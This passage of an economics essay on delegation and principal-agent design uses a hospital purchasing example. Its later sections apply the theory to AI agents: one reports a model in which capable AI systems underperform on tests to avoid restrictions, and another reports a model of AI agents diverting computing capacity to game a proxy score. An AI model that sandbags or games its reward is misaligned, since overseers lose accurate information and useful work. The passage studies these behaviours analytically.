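| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At *b* = 0.1, the benefit of the buyer's knowledge far outweighs the harm from the bias, and the cap adds little. At *b* = 0.3, letting the buyer choose freely is worse than fixing the order, but the cap is better than either. At *b* = 0.5, the buyer always wants at least 5,000 boxes and so always orders exactly the cap, which means the hospital would do just as well to set the order itself.

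The same formula shows that closer alignment helps most when bias is moderate. Reducing *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 saves 0.009, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.2 saves 0.025, and reducing it from 0.1 to zero saves 0.009. The savings are small at high bias because the buyer has little discretion, and at low bias because there is little bias left to remove. Above *b* = 0.5, closer alignment has no value unless it brings the bias below that level.

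With better information, the hospital could instead make its own forecast and decide alone. Its expected loss would then equal the variance of its forecasting error. At *b* = 0.3, this loss is smaller than under the capped buyer if the error's standard deviation is below about 2,300 boxes. At *b* = 0.1, the buyer is better aligned, so the standard deviation has to be below about 930 boxes before the hospital should take the decision back.

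### When a cap is the wrong restriction

The cap is the best rule because the right order is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) summarises a more general condition that Alonso and Matouschek found in 2008. The principal's average preferred decision over all cases up to *x* is subtracted from the decision the agent would choose at *x*, and the difference is multiplied by the probability of those cases. If the product is strictly convex in *x*, meaning that its slope keeps rising, the principal should permit a single decision or an unbroken range of them. In the glove example the product is *x*(*x* + *b* − *x*/2) = *x*²/2 + *bx*, which is convex whatever the bias.

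*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a case where a cap is not best. Suppose the right order is either 4,000 or 9,000 boxes, with equal probability, and the buyer again wants 1,000 more. If the hospital permits only those two orders, the buyer picks the right one each time, because the other is further from what the buyer wants. The best cap, 9,000, does worse because it also allows the orders in between, so the buyer orders 5,000 when 4,000 would be right, for an average loss of 0.005.

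A hospital that doesn't know how likely each case is can't rely on the cap's advantage. In the model by He and colleagues, the principal knows only the range of possible cases and judges each rule by its worst case. The best fixed rule then has a worst-case loss of *b*² or 1/4, whichever is smaller, where *b* is the agent's bias. When the bias is at most 1/2, no fixed restriction does better than full discretion by this standard, because any rule that still responds to the agent's knowledge exposes the principal to the full bias in at least one case.

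Choosing the rule at random can reduce the principal's worst average loss. At *b* = 0.5, the principal could fix the decision at 1/4 with probability one third, and otherwise let the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. This lowers the worst average loss from 0.25 to 0.1875, because the two rules produce large losses in different cases. The best random rule lowers it to 0.166. At *b* = 0.1, even the best random rule reduces the loss by only about 0.01 per cent.

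When the agent makes several decisions, the principal can also leave it free to choose only what it has no wish to distort. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that with two decisions it can be best to fix their sum and let the agent choose the difference. Suppose the buyer orders gloves for two wards and wants the same excess for each. If the hospital fixes the total, the buyer can't order more overall and has no reason to favour either ward, so the buyer splits the gloves as the hospital would. If the two wards' needs are independent, the loss from fixing the total is 1/12 for both wards together, whatever the bias. The loss from separate caps is 0.017 at *b* = 0.1 and 0.108 at *b* = 0.3, so the fixed total is better once the bias exceeds a quarter. A buyer who favours one of the wards would distort the split, and the advantage would shrink or disappear.

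### When the agent has to find the options

In the glove example the possible orders are known in advance, but a buyer looking for suppliers has to discover the options, and the hospital can only accept or reject what the buyer proposes. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent who sees options one at a time and must propose or discard each before seeing the next. The principal announces beforehand which proposals it will accept.

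Their example has two rounds. The first-round option is always worth 3 to the agent, but to the principal it is worth 8 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The second-round option is always worth 4 to the principal, but to the agent it is worth 16 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. A principal who searched without an agent would take the first option when it was worth 8 and otherwise wait for the second, for an average payoff of 5.

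If the principal will accept the option that is worth 16 to the agent, the agent always waits for it and the principal averages at most 4. The principal does better by refusing that option, even though it is worth as much to the principal as the alternative. The agent then proposes the option worth 8 when it appears, and the principal averages 4.25. This works only if the principal can see how much each option is worth to the agent. If the two options in the second round look the same, the principal can get no more than 4.

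Braun and colleagues bound the loss in terms of the misalignment between principal and agent. Let *R* be the largest ratio, in either direction, between an option's values to the two parties. The principal can always secure a share of what it would get by searching in person, and this guaranteed share shrinks no faster than 1/log *R*. If *R* rises from 10 to 1,000, the guarantee falls to a third of its earlier level. When the principal can't see the agent's values, the guarantee shrinks with 1/*R*, so the same rise reduces it to a hundredth. With no limit on *R*, the principal may get only about 1/*n* of the value when there are *n* rounds.

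A limit on *R* is a stronger requirement than a high correlation because it has to hold for every option. If one offer is worth a thousand times more to the buyer than to the hospital, *R* is at least 1,000, even if the two parties agree about all the others. Braun and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kleinberg and Kleinberg, in which the principal can secure a constant fraction of the value if the agent sees all the options before proposing one. A hospital could therefore gain by asking for all bids on the same day, without changing the buyer's aims or watching the search.

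### Agents whose aims are unknown

The analysis so far assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, drop this assumption for AI agents, whose preferences and abilities emerge from training. They describe a training method by the bias it is expected to produce and by the principal's uncertainty about that bias. They call a method more interpretable when it leaves less uncertainty. They find that alignment and interpretability are "substitutes in the instrument but complements in value".

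The glove cap shows how both can be true. If the bias may be any of several positive amounts, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided the largest bias is below the cap. The average squared bias equals the squared mean plus the variance, so reducing either the mean or the variance justifies a looser cap, and one reduction can substitute for the other.

Reducing an agent's average bias and reducing uncertainty about that bias reinforce each other in lowering the principal's loss. Suppose the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Replacing it with an agent whose bias is certainly 0.2 reduces the loss by 0.004. If the bias is instead equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, replacing the agent with one whose bias is certainly 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.007. When the average bias is smaller, the principal gives the agent more discretion and so gains more from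 certainty about the bias.

Bergemann and colleagues also ask whether a principal should let an AI system do more after it performs well on tests. They assume that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one. If more capable systems are less biased, the principal wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide what they can do. In their example, the principal does as well as if it had known each system's ability and bias. If more capable systems are more biased, the principal wants to restrict them, so a capable system gains by underperforming. The test results are then useless for setting permissions, and the best policy is to permit every system the same actions.

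### A guarantee without watching the agent

A principal who doesn't know all of the agent's options and can't see what the agent does can sometimes still protect itself through how it pays the agent. In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that a linear contract gives the best guarantee when the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions (*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, 2026). The simplest such contract gives the agent a fixed share of the output.

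Suppose the hospital knows that its buyer could run a careful tender, which would save $100,000 on average and cost the buyer $16,000 in effort. The hospital doesn't know what else the buyer might do. If the buyer receives a share *α* = 0.4 of the savings, the tender leaves the buyer with an average of 0.4 × $100,000 − $16,000 = $24,000. The buyer will choose something else only if it pays at least as well after effort. Because the cost of effort can't be negative, the buyer's share of the savings must average at least $24,000, so the savings must average at least $24,000/0.4 = $60,000. The hospital keeps 60 per cent of the savings, or at least $36,000 on average.

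For any share large enough to cover the cost of the tender, the same steps give

guarantee = (1 − *α*)(100 − 16/*α*).

This is 16 at *α* = 0.2, peaks at 36 when *α* = 0.4, and falls to about 29 at *α* = 0.6. The buyer has little reason to choose the tender over an easy action that saves almost nothing if the share is small, and a large share gives too much away. The hospital gets exactly 36 if the buyer finds an effortless way to save 60 and uses that instead of the tender. If the tender is the buyer's only option, the hospital gets 60.

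Under the sharing contract, the buyer can't do well unless the hospital does, but other contracts can be much less safe. A bonus of 40 for saving at least 50 would also make the tender worthwhile, but a buyer who could save exactly 50 without effort would do that instead and leave the hospital with 10.

Even with a contract of this shape, the guarantee weakens if the buyer benefits privately from a purchase. If an old colleague's company gives the buyer a private benefit worth 10, its savings need to average only 35 for the buyer to prefer it, and the guarantee falls to 21. The argument fails if an action can cause a loss that the buyer doesn't share. Suppose a gamble saves 130 half the time and costs the hospital 1,000 otherwise, and the buyer's pay can't fall below zero. The buyer expects 26 from the gamble and takes it, while the hospital loses 461 on average.

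The guarantee disappears when the buyer is paid a share of a proxy. Suppose the buyer receives 40 per cent of recorded discounts, and the tender's recorded and true savings are both 100. The buyer may know suppliers who will pad their list prices and then record a discount of 70, at no effort to the buyer. This would earn the buyer 28, more than the net 24 from the tender, so the hospital would pay 28 and save nothing. A padded discount of 1,000 would cost it 400. Even if discounts and savings are strongly correlated in its records, the hospital can't rule this out, because it doesn't know what the buyer can do.

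Auditing the records restores part of the guarantee. If an audit ensures that recorded savings never exceed true savings by more than *e*, the hospital still gets at least 36 − *e*. The guarantee is 26 when *e* = 10 and disappears once *e* reaches 36. The hospital has to know how much the buyer truly saved, though it still doesn't need to watch what the buyer does.

### When a misaligned agent serves the principal better

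Two recent finance papers find that a principal can do better with an agent who doesn't share its preferences than with one who does. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) consider a manager who divides a fixed resource between two activities. The manager privately learns how productive each activity is and how its measured performance will respond. The principal pays the manager according to both measures, one of which tracks true output better than the other.

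Strongly tying pay to the better measure makes managers use their private knowledge, but it also draws resources away from the badly measured activity. Raising the pay tied to the worse measure would mostly encourage managers to raise the measured result without improving the activity. If a manager already cares too much about the badly measured activity, that bias offsets the pull of resources away from it, so the principal can safely pay more for the well-measured one.

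Suppose the hospital wants its purchasing manager to divide time equally between savings and reliability. Let *r₁* and *r₂* be the correlations between measured and true performance in savings and reliability, and let *c* and *k* be how costly the manager and the hospital find it to depart from the division each prefers. If all outputs and measures vary equally, with a standard deviation of 1, the best manager's preferred share for savings differs from the hospital's by

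(*r₂* − *r₁*)/(3*c* + *k*).

With *r₁* = 0.9, *r₂* = 0.1 and *c* = *k* = 1, this is −0.2, so the hospital should hire someone who prefers to spend only 30 per cent of the time on savings. The table applies their formulas to four managers, with the best pay for each. The last column gives the surplus above what an aligned manager on a flat salary would produce.

| Manager's preferred share for savings | Pay rate on savings | Pay rate on reliability | Average share spent on savings | Extra surplus |
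|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 77% | 0.112 |
| 50% (aligned) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 63% | 0.152 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.165 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 37% | 0.152 |

The aligned manager spends too much time on savings because savings earn bonuses. The manager who prefers to spend 30 per cent of the time on savings spends 50 per cent on average, as the hospital prefers, and responds more strongly to news about savings. The gain to the hospital is modest, and a manager twice as biased is no better than an aligned one. On a flat salary without bonuses, the manager who prefers 30 per cent would spend 30 per cent, and the hospital would be better off with an aligned manager.

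Chaigneau and Sahuguet prove that an aligned manager is best in four cases:

- The manager has no useful private information.
- The measures are unrelated to output.
- The measures reveal output perfectly.
- One of the measures shows exactly how the manager divided the resource, but carries no information about how productive that activity was.

In the last two cases, better monitoring removes the reason to hire a biased manager. Under the formula, an aligned manager is also the better choice when the measures are equally good, if outputs and measures vary equally. To benefit from a biased manager, the principal also has to know the manager's bias. A hospital that misjudges it could end up with someone worse than an aligned manager.

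*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) applies essentially the same model to companies that pursue both profit and social or environmental impact. Many such companies tie executives' pay almost entirely to the share price, which critics take as a sign of insincerity. In the model, a sincere company might do this because it relies on the manager's own convictions for impact and needs strong financial incentives to counterbalance them. When firms compete for managers, those that measure impact worst hire the managers most biased towards it. These managers can then earn a rent, so the firm doesn't keep the whole benefit.

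Both the theory and the critics' explanation fit the observed pay. A better test would be whether firms choose less impact-minded managers when measures of impact improve, as the theory predicts. An insincere firm would have no particular reason to do so.

A principal may also want an agent whose beliefs differ from its own. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), the best agent is less sure than the principal about which answer is most likely, so it considers more alternatives worth investigating. A hospital that strongly expects one supplier to be the best might learn more from a buyer who is less sure.

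### When many firms rely on diverting agents

The remedies so far involve a single principal. Pinter models many firms connected by wages and a shared risk, with AI agents that divert computing capacity from profitable work to a proxy score.

Price changes discourage agents that value profit from diverting capacity. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI work for their staff to build on, so they want fewer staff and wages fall. Because useful capacity is scarcer and staff wages are lower, one more unit of useful work adds more to profit. With the parameters of Pinter's main numerical example, diverting half of all capacity would raise this added profit by 59 per cent if wages stayed the same, and by 74 per cent after they fell. The increase gives agents that value profit more reason to return to useful work, but it would not affect an agent that cared only about its score.

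Common risk weakens this restraint. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely. Such a loss destroys income but leaves the agents' scores intact. An agent that expects others to divert a lot therefore expects less of its own firm's profit to survive, and has less reason to work for that profit.

In Pinter's example, the common loss destroys 99 per cent of output. Without this risk, agents would divert about 1.4 per cent of capacity. With it, agents' expectations can be correct at three levels of diversion, about 3, 35 and 87 per cent. At 3 per cent, firms expect to keep 86 per cent of their income, so useful work is still worthwhile. At 87 per cent, they expect to keep about 2 per cent, and the proxy score is worth more to the agent than nearly all useful work. Small errors in expectations die out near the lowest and highest levels but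 grow near the middle one.

Pinter chose these parameters to show that several outcomes are possible. Pinter also asked AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates imply a single outcome, with diversion between 1 and 7 per cent and common risk adding at most 0.13 percentage points. A more pessimistic combination within one model's stated ranges would produce three outcomes, although no model proposed it. These estimates are guesses by language models, so they give little assurance that diversion is low.

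Firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn. Verification reduces diversion, but when every firm verifies more, wages rise and undo part of the benefit, as in the previous section's example. Each firm ignores this effect on wages when it decides how much verification to buy, so without common risk, firms would buy slightly too much. With common risk, verification also makes the shared loss less likely, a benefit that no single firm takes into account. Given both effects, more verification could leave people better or worse off.

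Moving money from AI capacity to verification avoids this problem. Suppose firms have 100 units of capacity and their agents divert 10. If the firms cut capacity by 2 units and spend the money on tests that reduce diversion from 10 to 8, useful capacity stays at 90. Useful output therefore stays the same, and nothing pushes wages up. Lower diversion makes the common loss less likely, and agents respond by doing more useful work. Pinter shows that a small shift of this kind raises welfare if firms start from the mix they would choose for themselves. The firms have to act together, because one firm's shift barely changes the common risk.

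Pinter derives this result for a one-sector economy with some initial diversion and weak risk feedback, meaning that agents respond to one more unit of diversion by adding less than another unit. With two sectors, cutting capacity can do harm. If makers of consumer devices install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other, so a regulator would need to know which sector's expansion restrains the other's agents.
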